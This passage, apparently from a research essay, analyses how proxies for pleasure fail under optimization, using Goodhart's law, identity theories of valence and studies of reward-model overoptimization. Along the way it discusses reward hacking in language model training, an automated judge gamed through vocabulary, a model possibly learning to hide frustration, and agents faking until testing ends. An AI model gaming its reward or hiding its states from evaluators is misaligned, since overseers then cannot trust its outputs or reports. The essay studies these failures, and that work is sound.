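If the payment is 12, real pleasure costs 10 to produce and a fake costs 1, inspectors must catch more than 75% of fakes to make faking less profitable than producing real pleasure. A fine of 24 for each detected fake, on top of the lost payment, lowers the threshold to 25%. Raising the cost of a fake also lowers it, and if a fake costs as much as real pleasure, any chance of detection is enough.

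All of this assumes that inspectors can tell a fake from the real thing. Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds exams in more subjects, which does nothing to stop students who cheat.

Andrews and Birch want to find signs of sentience that can't be gamed. They propose studying animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as vertebrates, octopuses and insects, and looking for shared features of brain organization. If one of these features turned out to be essential to sentience, a system that had it might really be sentient. But there may be only three such lineages, or even one, and nobody has identified an essential feature. Finding one would also show only whether a system can feel, while a foundation that buys pleasure needs to know how much the system feels and whether the feeling is good.

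#### Using a very simple proxy

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also suggests combining a very simple proxy with a very thorough search, which leaves adversaries little room to add anything for their own benefit, though Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good plan. A search for any plan that reaches Mars might return one that includes building a dangerous AI. A search for the fastest possible trip might exclude that plan, because building the AI takes time, but the fastest trip probably involves accelerations that would kill the passengers.

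If a foundation bought only the highest opioid activity per joule, builders would have no spare energy to use for their own purposes. But they would also have none for the sensations, connected hotspots or other mechanisms that pleasure may require, so this defence against adversaries would make extremal failure more likely.

#### Separating measurement from payment

The people who certify pleasure should not profit from a high figure, but the developer of a language model often assesses its welfare. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports an average emotional tone of 5.50 during training, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 is neutral. It also describes bursts of frustration that became less common as training went on. The company says it tries to fix problems in training that cause such behaviour, but is unsure of their root cause. It also says it wants Claude to express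 any negative internal states it has. A fix might remove the cause of the frustration or only teach the model to hide the frustration, and the transcripts would look better either way.

Outside assessors would have less reason to prefer the flattering interpretation. But they would need access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models such as Claude do not usually give them, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the deception experiment on Claude. Using outside assessors also would not prevent unintended gaming, because a model that learned to describe happiness from human writing will describe it just as convincingly to an assessor with no stake in the answer.

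## Which failures remain if pleasure is identical to a physical state

Every failure described so far requires felt pleasure to differ from the quantity that the optimizer raises. Many philosophers would deny that the two must differ. If pleasure is identical to a physical state, as water is to H₂O, then maximizing that state is maximizing pleasure.

### Three versions of the objection

The oldest version is the mind–brain identity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* describes as the view that experiences "just are brain processes, not merely correlated with brain processes". Smart insisted on strict identity in *Sensations and brain processes* (1959). One objection was that people can describe their aches while knowing nothing about the brain. Smart answered that people can also talk about the evening star without knowing that it is the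 morning star. On this view, the target is a particular kind of neural activity, and hedonium might have to be made of neurons.

Functionalists think that identifying pleasure with a physical state is too narrow. Creatures with very different brains may have feelings like ours, in which case one kind of feeling corresponds to many kinds of physical state (Hill 2019, *Mind, identity theory of*). Functionalists therefore identify pleasure with what a state does, and a computer might do the same thing. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, identifies valence with a specific function, the signed evaluation of whether an outcome took a learner towards its goals or away from them. Anything that learns must make this evaluation, and on this view, adding a separate feeling would be like adding heat to the motion of molecules.

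Illusionists accept that a burnt finger hurts, but deny that the hurting has the private, indescribable, non-physical character that people attribute to it. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* therefore treats making hedonium as detailed empirical work. The essay gives illusionism a probability of about 60%, but argues that the project makes sense even if illusionism is false. Almost every theory ties the content of experience closely to physical processes, so a good mechanistic blueprint would probably produce pleasure on the right hardware.

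Supporters of the symmetry theory of valence agree that the solution is to find the true signature of pleasure instead of relying on its correlates. Johnson argued in *How understanding valence could help make future AIs* (2015) that an exact definition of pleasure in terms of information could make it simpler to decide what an advanced AI should value.

### The four failures, one at a time

Let P be the physical quantity that somebody identifies with pleasure. The discrepancy between the reading M and felt pleasure G then has two parts:

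ξ = (M − P) + (P − G).

M − P is the instrument's error, and P − G is the error in the identity. If the identity is correct, P − G is zero in every possible state, including states nobody has seen and states that an electrode or a dishonest builder has produced. If the instrument is also perfect, none of the four failures can occur. The highest reading belongs to the most pleasant state, the relation between the reading and pleasure can't change at the extremes, any method of raising P raises pleasure, and builders can get a high reading only by producing pleasure.

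Even if pleasure is identical to a physical state, an instrument can still measure that state imperfectly. Physicists know what temperature is, but thermometers still have random errors, and a medical one stops at about 42 °C. Holding a match under the bulb raises the reading without warming the room. A child who wants a day off school may fake a fever by heating the thermometer with a hot-water bottle.

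A pleasure sensor would have the same weaknesses. If its readings correlated with P at 0.9, the state with the highest reading out of 1,000 would have an expected pleasure 2.92 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 for a perfect sensor. The sensor might also saturate, respond to a current applied directly to it, or have flaws that builders could exploit.

But these would be ordinary engineering problems. Because P is physical, engineers could measure the errors by comparing several kinds of sensor and taking some devices apart. An inspector who opened a device and found P missing would know it was a fake. A correct identity would therefore be very useful, even with a mediocre instrument.

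| Failure | Correct identity, imperfect instrument | Nearly correct identity, perfect instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Random error inflates the highest readings | Selection favours states whose pleasure the definition overstates |
| Extremal | The sensor saturates or distorts | The definition stops working in unfamiliar states |
| Causal | Someone changes the sensor and not the state | Someone produces the defined state without a condition that pleasure needs |
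| Adversarial | Builders fool the sensor | Builders meet the definition as cheaply as possible |

The harm from a nearly correct identity depends on where its errors are. A definition that overstates every pleasure by 1% does very little harm, but one that is exactly right in every case anyone has examined and badly wrong elsewhere is much more dangerous.

Suppose someone defines temperature by the average kinetic energy of an object's molecules. This works well for objects at rest, but the correct definition counts only the molecules' random motion and leaves out the motion of the object as a whole. By the faulty definition, a block of ice travelling at one kilometre per second has a temperature of roughly 700 °C. An optimizer using this definition to heat the world might speed objects up without warming them, even if its instruments were perfect.

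A definition of pleasure could similarly omit something that every living subject has, such as a working connection between the hotspots and the rest of the brain. Suppose the truth is

G = P × C,

where C is 1 in every brain that researchers have studied and 0 in some of the hardware that an optimizer could build. Data from those brains would fit G = P perfectly, however much of it there was. If C costs energy, an optimizer that wants the most P per joule will remove it. Extremal failure is therefore the main danger with a nearly correct identity, and better instruments do nothing to prevent it.

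### What different theories would maximize

Theories that agree about ordinary pleasures can recommend very different kinds of hedonium. Berg's theory already leaves an optimizer with awkward choices.

If positive prediction error is pleasure, a program can get more of it by learning more slowly. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 in every round. Its prediction of the reward starts at 0, and after each round it closes a fraction α of the gap between the prediction and the reward. Its prediction errors are 1, 1 − α, (1 − α)², and so on, which add up to 1/α. The total is 10 if α is 0.1 and 1,000 if α is 0.001.

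If the learning rate α is zero, the program's surprise never fades and the total grows without limit. But Berg holds that a system that evaluates without learning, such as a thermostat, feels nothing. The designs with the most pleasure are therefore almost identical to designs with none. An optimizer could choose a learning rate so small that learning never changed what the program did, and the definition would still count the program as a learner.

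Berg also writes that an agent that fully expects a large penalty still feels bad when it arrives, because the penalty thwarts a goal. Prediction error, as usually calculated, would be near zero in that case, so valence must depend on how outcomes compare with goals as well as with expectations. An optimizer would build pessimistic systems if it measured outcomes against expectations, and very easily satisfied ones if it measured them against goals.

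#### A command or a judgement of value

*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) compares two philosophical theories of valence. According to *imperativism*, valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. Pleasant experiences include the instruction "more of this!" and unpleasant ones "less of this!". According to *evaluativism*, valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal (its adaptive value). It does so without concepts, much as people can see that one crowd is larger than another without counting.

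Carruthers favours evaluativism for three main reasons. First, valence guides learning and decisions because it carries information about value, so adding a command explains nothing more. Second, brain imaging finds signals of valence mainly in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, not in the areas that plan actions, where one would expect commands. Third, a gruesome accident attracts people's attention, although a command of "less of this!" should make them look away.

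The first argument is the strongest. The imaging evidence is less persuasive because people who lose the orbitofrontal cortex keep most of their pleasures, so activity there may only track valence. Carruthers accepts that emotions trigger urges to act that are separate from valence, so an imperativist could say that one of these urges makes people look at the accident despite the command to stop. Carruthers also doubts that introspection can settle the matter, since on both theories people will judge what they enjoy to be good and want to continue it.

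The theories nevertheless imply different designs. If valence is a command, a builder would make a system that gives itself the strongest possible instruction to continue its present experience. If valence represents value, the builder needs a system that represents something as enormously good for it, which is harder. Carruthers relies on accounts of representation in which a signal stands for value because its role depends on the information it carries about value. A signal fixed at its maximum carries no information, so on these accounts it may represent nothing, even if the circuit looks exactly like one in a delighted person's brain.

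On each theory, the other's hedonium could therefore be worthless. Maximizing valence might fail even with the correct theory of it, because Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious. In one of his examples, a bored proofreader reads the word "island" and suddenly starts daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. The memory became active unconsciously, and its positive valence brought it into consciousness, so the valence came before the feeling. An optimizer might therefore produce a great deal of valence that nobody felt.

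Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, raises a similar difficulty for programs. Suppose a program increases a counter labelled "My_happiness" and repeats the claim that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would describe extreme misery. Armstrong argues that a program's symbols get their meaning from its interactions with a world, which it must be able to predict with some success. Real hedonium would then have to be much larger and more varied than people imagine. For example, a program that expects to become happier needs expectations that can turn out wrong, which is impossible if it repeats the same moment forever.

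This is a good argument against programs that merely describe pleasure. It is less convincing against programs that might feel it, because a rat presumably enjoys sugar without any symbol for happiness. But if valence represents value, as Carruthers believes, even the rat's enjoyment depends on a connection to something outside the signal.

### Testing an identity where nobody can report

Anyone who touched the ice would know that the definition of temperature was wrong. Researchers can test a definition of pleasure on people, who can say how they feel, but they would have no such check when applying it to hardware that may not feel anything.

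Simplicity is the usual reason for preferring an identity to a correlation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* recounts that Smart thought no conceivable experiment could distinguish the identity theory from epiphenomenalism, on which brain processes produce separate feelings that have no effects. Smart chose identity because it assumes less. This is a reasonable argument for identifying pleasure with something physical, but it leaves open which physical state that is. In a healthy person, activity in one hotspot may occur only together with activity in the others, in a brain that is also conscious and connected to a body. Pleasure could be identical to the activity in the one hotspot, to the activity in the whole network, or to the network's activity in a conscious brain connected to a body. People's reports fit all three, and in many of the cases that would distinguish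 them, the subject could no longer report.

Berg proposes testing AI systems by removing the components that compute progress towards goals, to see whether a system loses both its ability to learn and its coherent reports of good and bad feelings. A second test would reverse the sign of the evaluation to see whether the system's reports reverse too. If learning changed without the reports, or the reports without learning, that would count against the theory, so the tests are worth doing. If both changed together, this would show that the reports depend on the evaluation, but not that the evaluation feels like anything. Language models' reports about themselves are unreliable in any case. A program that learns a single number makes no reports, and it is much closer to what a builder of hedonium would mass-produce.

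#### The dispute over the conscious grid

Integrated information theory shows what can happen when supporters of an identity claim follow it to an extreme. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information, measured by Φ, that requires physical and not just functional integration. The theory is about consciousness, but people who identify pleasure with a physical state could have the same argument.

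In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson says that the simple systems with a higher Φ than a human brain include a very large version of the calculation behind error correction on CDs and DVDs.

Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, accepted that very simple systems can be conscious, even a flat grid of identical logic gates, and argued that science often overturns common sense. Aaronson replies in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that a definition has to get the clear cases right before it can overturn common sense. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. Tononi had himself relied on clear cases when he defended the theory on the grounds that it implies the cerebellum is unconscious.

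Aaronson has the better argument. IIT's simplicity doesn't answer his objection, which Pautz (2018) discusses in *What is IIT?* while calling the theory simple and elegant. Clear cases can show that a proposed identity is false, but they can't confirm that one holds for hedonium, which is unlike any of them. The dispute also matters in practice, because someone who believes that Φ is consciousness may see the supposedly conscious grid as a discovery and start building more of them, while someone who uses Φ as a proxy will see the grid as a warning that the proxy has failed.

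### If there is nothing left to check

Illusionists can reply that the demand for validation rests on a mistake. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* compares it to a nineteenth-century biologist learning how organisms maintain, organize and reproduce themselves, then asking which of these processes generates life. None of them does, because being alive consists of all of them together. The essay suggests asking what a system represents, what it seeks and avoids, how it reacts to frustration, what it remembers and how it monitors itself. Once researchers know all this and how it fits together, there is no further fact to discover about whether the system really feels pleasure.

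If illusionism is true, this is a good answer to the worry that a device might do everything a happy person's brain does and still lack the feeling. But hedonium would do as little of this as possible, so its builder has to decide which few features of pleasure to keep. Whether the result counts as pleasure could be like the question of whether viruses are alive. Biologists can know every relevant fact about viruses and still disagree, because viruses reproduce but have no metabolism of their own. Very little depends on how viruses are classified, but the whole value of the project could depend on whether hedonium counts as pleasure.

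People who are enjoying themselves may laugh, pay attention, try to continue, remember the occasion fondly and judge it to be good. Laughter is presumably inessential, since many animals can't laugh. The essay acknowledges that it is much harder to say which of the other features matter morally, and that an illusionist can't simply answer "whichever ones produce the feeling". It also expresses doubt that anyone can derive the answer from empirical facts.

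The problem is worse for the stricter illusionism of the philosopher Keith Frankish, who holds that the felt qualities people attribute to their experiences don't exist and that we need to explain why they seem to. On this view, a builder might maximize a device's false impression that it has wonderful feelings. Some people would say pleasure was never more than that impression, while others would see this as a reason not to build the device. Measuring the device couldn't settle who was right, so even an optimizer with complete information about it could maximize features that give nobody a reason to care about it.

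The essay's plan is more cautious. Researchers would gather evidence about pleasure and pain, list indicators, design prototypes and look for similar mechanisms in existing AI systems, and build the prototypes only if that was cheap. An incomplete list could still help people decide which systems deserve protection, because the features it omits will often accompany the listed ones in systems that nobody designed to match the list. But an optimizer that maximized the listed features with the fewest resources would tend to leave the others out.

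## How each failure changes as optimization grows stronger

A flawed measure of pleasure can be useful in a mild search but harmful in a thorough one. How soon it becomes harmful depends on how it fails and how strongly the optimizer maximizes it.

### Measuring optimization strength

When an optimizer selects from a pool, the simplest measure of its strength is the number of candidates, *n*. Each doubling of the pool adds one *bit* of selection, so picking the best of 1,000 states takes about 10 bits and the best of a million takes about 20.

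Many optimizers don't choose from a fixed pool. Training, for example, adjusts a language model a little at a time so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Researchers then use *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) to measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. For each answer the optimized model gives, they calculate how many times likelier it has become, and they average the logarithms of these ratios. A model that hasn't changed has a divergence of zero. Picking the best of *n* also has a divergence,

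KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

with a natural logarithm. This gives 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 12.8 for a million, though it is only an upper limit if candidates can tie.

Distance from the start is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring answers, had to move much further than selection to achieve the same improvement. Some changes add distance without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect it a lot. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which one revision to the written instructions raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations now used vocabulary the judge favoured.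 The system had become no more precise at identifying defects. In a brain, scrambling the visual cortex would be a large change but might not affect pleasure, while a drug in one cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens can double 'liking'.

An intervention may raise a reading without any search. If an electrode lifts a reading to six standard deviations above average, selection could match it only by searching about a billion natural states. The reading is therefore the best common measure for comparing an electrode with a search. Gao's team likewise found their two methods more alike when comparing them by proxy score instead of distance.

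### The four failures side by side

| Failure | When it starts | Effect of stronger optimization | Would a moderate test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, with light-tailed errors | With the first selection | The gap between reading and pleasure widens, but pleasure still rises | Yes, given a second measure with independent errors |
| Extremal | Beyond the range where the proxy works | Pleasure levels off or falls, sometimes abruptly | Often not |
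| Causal | With the first intervention that bypasses pleasure | The reading rises without pleasure, and a wider search finds cheaper ways to raise it | Yes, if researchers measure pleasure separately |
| Adversarial | When somebody gains from a high reading | Fakes become more common and harder to detect as the stakes and the other agents' ability grow | Often not, since agents may wait until testing ends |

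The first row changes when large errors are common, because pleasure can then fall back to the average of the whole pool.

Causal failure depends less on the size of an intervention than on its target. A small dose of dopamine in the wrong place fails just as a large one does, so researchers can discover the mistake in a small trial. But a stronger optimizer also considers more ways to raise the reading. Suppose raising it by one point takes 10 units of effort with a good meal, 2 with an injection, and 1 with an adjustment to the scanner. An optimizer that can find only meals will produce pleasure. One that finds the injection will use that instead, and one that finds the scanner's settings will change those without affecting the brain. Bostrom's AI follows this pattern when it moves from giving helpful answers to using electrodes.

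Adversarial failure depends on the stakes because finding a flaw in a sensor costs money. A builder who would have to spend a million pounds to find one won't do so for a contract worth half a million, but will for one worth a billion. The optimizer's own search can also become strong enough to find candidates with goals of their own.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that the failures tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Failures of pleasure proxies fit this order only loosely. Olds's electrodes produced a causal failure with almost no search, and a language model can mimic feelings convincingly before anyone has tried to maximize its happiness. The order is more useful as a warning that a proxy that has avoided the early failures may still be vulnerable to the later ones.

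### A boundary that moderate tests miss

A simple model shows how extremal failure can escape notice. Suppose readings are normally distributed and felt pleasure is zero in any state whose reading is more than 4 standard deviations above average. Below that boundary, expected pleasure is 50 units at an average reading and rises by 5 units for each standard deviation. An optimizer picks the state with the highest reading.

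| Candidates | Bits of selection | Chance that the winner is past the boundary | Expected pleasure | Expected pleasure if there were no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.03% | 58 | 58 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.3% | 62 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3% | 64 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 27% | 50 | 69 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 96% | 3 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | Almost 100% | 0 | 74 |

About one state in 32,000 lies past the boundary, so the probability that a pool of *n* states contains none is (1 − 1/32,000)^*n*. The chances in the third column come from this formula. Expected pleasure peaks at a pool of roughly 700 states and collapses within a few more doublings of the pool size.

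A careful researcher could easily miss this. Suppose the researcher searches 1,000 states, checks how the highest-scoring one feels, and repeats the test twenty times with new states. There is a 53% chance that all twenty top scorers feel good. If one feels like nothing, the researcher might reasonably blame a faulty scan. An optimizer that then uses the approved measure to search a million states will almost certainly choose one with no pleasure.

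The result is also very sensitive to where the boundary lies. If the boundary is at 3 standard deviations, the winner has an even chance of being past it in a pool of about 500. At 4 standard deviations, the pool size for an even chance is about 22,000, and at 5 it is about 2.4 million. An error of one standard deviation in estimating the boundary therefore changes the estimated safe pool size by a factor of 40 or more.

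Some extremal failures are gradual. When a proxy misses a curve in its relationship to pleasure, pleasure tapers off, and a test at moderate optimization strength may catch the start of the decline. But experiments have also produced sudden failures. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game, and made the programs more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. Performance on the true goal fell under five of the proxies, and under four of those it dropped suddenly at some level of capability.

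In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road for good, which kept the main traffic moving fast but left the passengers stuck. This could not be foreseen from the smaller networks' behaviour, and Pan's team concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not predict every such failure. Under the other four proxies, though, greater capability did not harm the goal, so stronger optimization doesn't always make a flawed proxy fail.

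### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how a goal rises and falls as optimization of a learned proxy continues. They worked with *reward models*, programs that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because asking people is expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the *gold* score. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies, then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

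The gold score typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- selection of the best of *n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes how much early optimization helps, and β describes how quickly the help runs out. With selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the score peaked with a pool of 100 candidates, a pool of about 5 million would undo all the gains. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains disappear at about 2.7 times that distance.

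These curves are much gentler than the threshold model's. Gao's team found the formula for selection using pools of up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000, so in this setting moderate tests were a good guide to the effects of stronger optimization. Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

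The team also interpreted the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. Regressional failure alone, with normally distributed errors, could not make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall, and hence most of β, to extremal failure, as optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. The gold score's initial slope was also lower than the proxy's, and they attributed this shortfall in α to regressional failure. Causal failure would look much the same as regressional failure. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting long answers then does not improve quality. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial failure, and warned that the formulas may break down for models that are.

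This reading is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the curves alone, because errors with a heavier tail could also make the gold score fall. The gold score is also only a model's output. Gao's team acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, although that gap is the central problem in the case of pleasure.

One of their calculations suggests a partial remedy, which is to split the distance *d* into *k* equal stages, and to collect fresh judgements and retrain the proxy between stages. The formula for reinforcement learning predicts that this would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k* compared with a single stage. Retraining reduces extremal failure because the proxy is trained on the new kinds of answer, but it does not reduce the regressional loss in α. Researchers could use the same method for pleasure as long as the subjects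 can still report how they feel.

### Later measurements

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways a goal can change as selection grows stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the point where a rise turns into a fall the *hacking threshold*, and offer a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point. If that were true in general, optimization could continue after the goal had fallen and begun to recover, without the goal falling again.

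They state the theorem for any bounded goal, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Let *u* be a state's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its pleasure be 108*u* − 192*u*² + 100*u*³. Expected pleasure is 15.0 for a single random state. Choosing the state with the highest proxy score gives an expected pleasure of 16.0 from two random states, 15.1 from ten and 16.0 from a thousand, so expected pleasure changes direction twice. The theorem holds when pleasure itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but researchers would have to know that in advance. Khalaf's method for finding the threshold also requires examples of the true goal.

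The amount of data matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy (here M is not the reading) and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. For selection, K is roughly log *n*, so the number of candidates can safely grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

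Aouad's team tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), and pools of up to 8,192 answers. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain when the labels were accurate, and about 95% when a third of them were wrong. A plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. With either form, the peak gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

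Their mathematical model assumes that each candidate's value is independent of the others', so an optimizer learns nothing about candidates that never appeared in a comparison. With no comparisons, the greatest possible gain is zero, however long the search. Real proxies do generalize, and data from human brains presumably provide some information about similar brains. But researchers have no comparisons for hardware that can't report its feelings, so any gain in felt pleasure there depends on how well the proxy generalizes.

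A more accurate proxy can be a worse one to optimize. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories that scored well with an automated judge. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a larger reference model more often than judges that answered immediately. But training against the judges that answered immediately led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

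In one run with a reasoning judge, the reference model's rating of the writer rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460 of training. By then, a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge was rated 542, so the more accurate judge had produced the worse writer. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Similarly, a pleasure signature that separates pleasant scans from neutral ones more accurately than its rivals could be the worst of them to maximize.

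### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can predict whether optimizing a general-purpose AI will eventually do harm. In their account, a trained system never satisfies its objective exactly, because its data, capacity and training time are limited. The objective also never matches what its developers want, because nobody can express human preferences fully in mathematics. Whether optimization eventually does harm depends on how common large discrepancies are, and nobody can work that out without a formal description of the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

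The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third relies on theorems about particular families of distributions. Maier's team extend these to AI systems in general, and they call harmful optimization only a "plausible default". The third step also too quickly treats a goal that can't be written down as one that can't be learned about. Readers can judge stories even though nobody can define good writing mathematically, and a developer with enough judgements can estimate where quality peaks. Aouad's formula is a rule for making that estimate, which has some value even though it may be wrong if there is an abrupt boundary further on.

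The argument is stronger for pleasure than for most goals, because researchers can't measure felt pleasure even once in stripped-down hardware. This also makes the conclusion hard to act on. Maier's team recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but researchers can't tell how large the margin has to be without knowing the breaking point.

#### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with the options that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. Choosing among these at random yields an average value V₀. A system then learns about its environment and leans towards the options that a proxy favours, choosing each with a probability proportional to

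exp(λ × expected proxy score).

λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the system chooses at random, and when λ is very high, it almost always chooses the option with the highest proxy score. By the theorem, some proxy and some positive λ do better than V₀, however little information the proxy can carry about people's wishes.

Weak optimization of strength λ changes the average value of the true goal by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the goal. If the two are positively correlated among the starting options, weak enough optimization therefore raises the goal's average value. Only stronger optimization brings in the states where the correlation fails.

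The theorem assumes that there are finitely many options and outcomes, that only outcomes matter, and that some of the starting options may turn out better than others. It proves that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but doesn't identify them or show how much they improve on V₀. A particular measure of pleasure might not be a suitable proxy. The system also never leaves its starting set of options. If that set contains only ordinary human and animal lives, the theorem supports a mild preference for lives with higher readings and does not apply to hedonium.

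Another of their theorems gives a lower limit on the information a proxy must contain to be safe under full optimization. In simplified form, the limit is a measure of how rare acceptable outcomes are, divided by the chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. If a random goal would yield an average value of 0.01 and the minimum acceptable value is 0.5, the measure of rarity is about 2.3 bits. If the chance of bringing about each outcome is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

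A requirement of 290 megabytes is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues' conclusion that the requirement would be prohibitive in practice holds only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer than in this example, or harder to attain. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They relax this assumption in an extension, but only by grouping outcomes that have the same value.

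### What limits on strength cost

When its proxy may be unreliable, an optimizer can hold back in several ways. *Early stopping* ends the search or training before the expected peak. Gao's team found that a penalty on KL divergence, which developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point, had much the same effect as early stopping. A *cap* rejects any state whose proxy reading exceeds a set maximum.

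*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, chooses at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring option. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the proxy overstates the goal by no more than *c* on average across the trusted distribution, it overstates the chosen option's value by no more than *c*/*f* on average. This holds even if all the error falls in the top fraction, because the random choice spreads the error over that whole fraction.

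In the threshold model, the forecast is wrong only for the 1 in 32,000 states that lie past the boundary, where it predicts about 71 units but the actual value is zero. Averaged over all states, the overstatement is about 0.002 units. Choosing at random from the top 1% raises it to about 0.2 units, whether the pool contains a thousand states or a trillion.

The next table compares the methods for an optimizer with access to a million states, when the boundary is at 4 standard deviations, when it is closer than expected, and when there is none.

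| Rule | Boundary at 4 | Boundary at 3 | No boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest reading | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Stop after 1,000 states and take the highest | 64 | 17 | 66 |
| Take the highest reading below a cap of 3.5 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Choose at random from the top 1% | 63 | 54 | 63 |

A cap is the best method if the optimizer knows roughly where the proxy stops tracking pleasure, but it is useless if set too high. Quantilization yields a few units less pleasure but protects much better against a wrong guess about where that point is. If the proxy tracks pleasure over the whole range, quantilization yields 11 units less than taking the maximum.

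Quantilization has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Someone has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate its average error. Choosing a smaller *f* seems to improve results until they collapse. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize. Quantilization also doesn't help if adversaries can fill the top fraction, as the builders did when they supplied all ten of the highest-scoring designs in a thousand.

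The risk also depends on whether a design is copied. In the model, a random choice from the top 1% has a 0.3% chance of landing past the boundary. A builder who chooses separately for each of a trillion devices will lose about 0.3% of the possible pleasure, while one who copies a single design a trillion times has a 0.3% chance of producing no pleasure at all. Their expected totals are the same, but only the builder who varies the designs can be confident of a good result. Varying the designs costs more than mass-producing one.

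For someone who wants the most pleasure possible, the larger drawback is the trusted distribution. We can check readings against reports only in living people, and a quantilizer restricted to human brains would never build hedonium. Even the best 1% of human experiences require all the energy that a human brain and body consume.

A strict maximizer may therefore refuse the limit. Suppose a radical design has a 10% chance of producing 1,000 times as much pleasure as a cautious one, and otherwise produces none. Its expected pleasure is 100 times higher, so anyone who cares only about expected pleasure should choose it if the 10% is accurate. But if a powerful search picked the design for its high reading, the chance that its pleasure is real may be far below 10%, and may keep falling as the search improves. A maximizer would also do better to delay the gamble while research can still raise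 the odds, unless waiting loses more pleasure than the research is likely to save.

### Are the four types well drawn?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes two main criticisms of Garrabrant's scheme. One is that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average, even among the very tall, then height remains as good a measure after a team starts selecting for it. The team doesn't get the best possible player, but that is expected with an imperfect measure. The post would apply the term "Goodhart's law" only to losses beyond this unavoidable one.

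The objection is right about normally distributed errors, which only require a lower forecast. But it doesn't cover errors with heavy tails, where selecting for a high reading destroys the relation with pleasure. It may therefore be better to separate errors that leave selection useful from errors that don't, since "regressional" now covers both.

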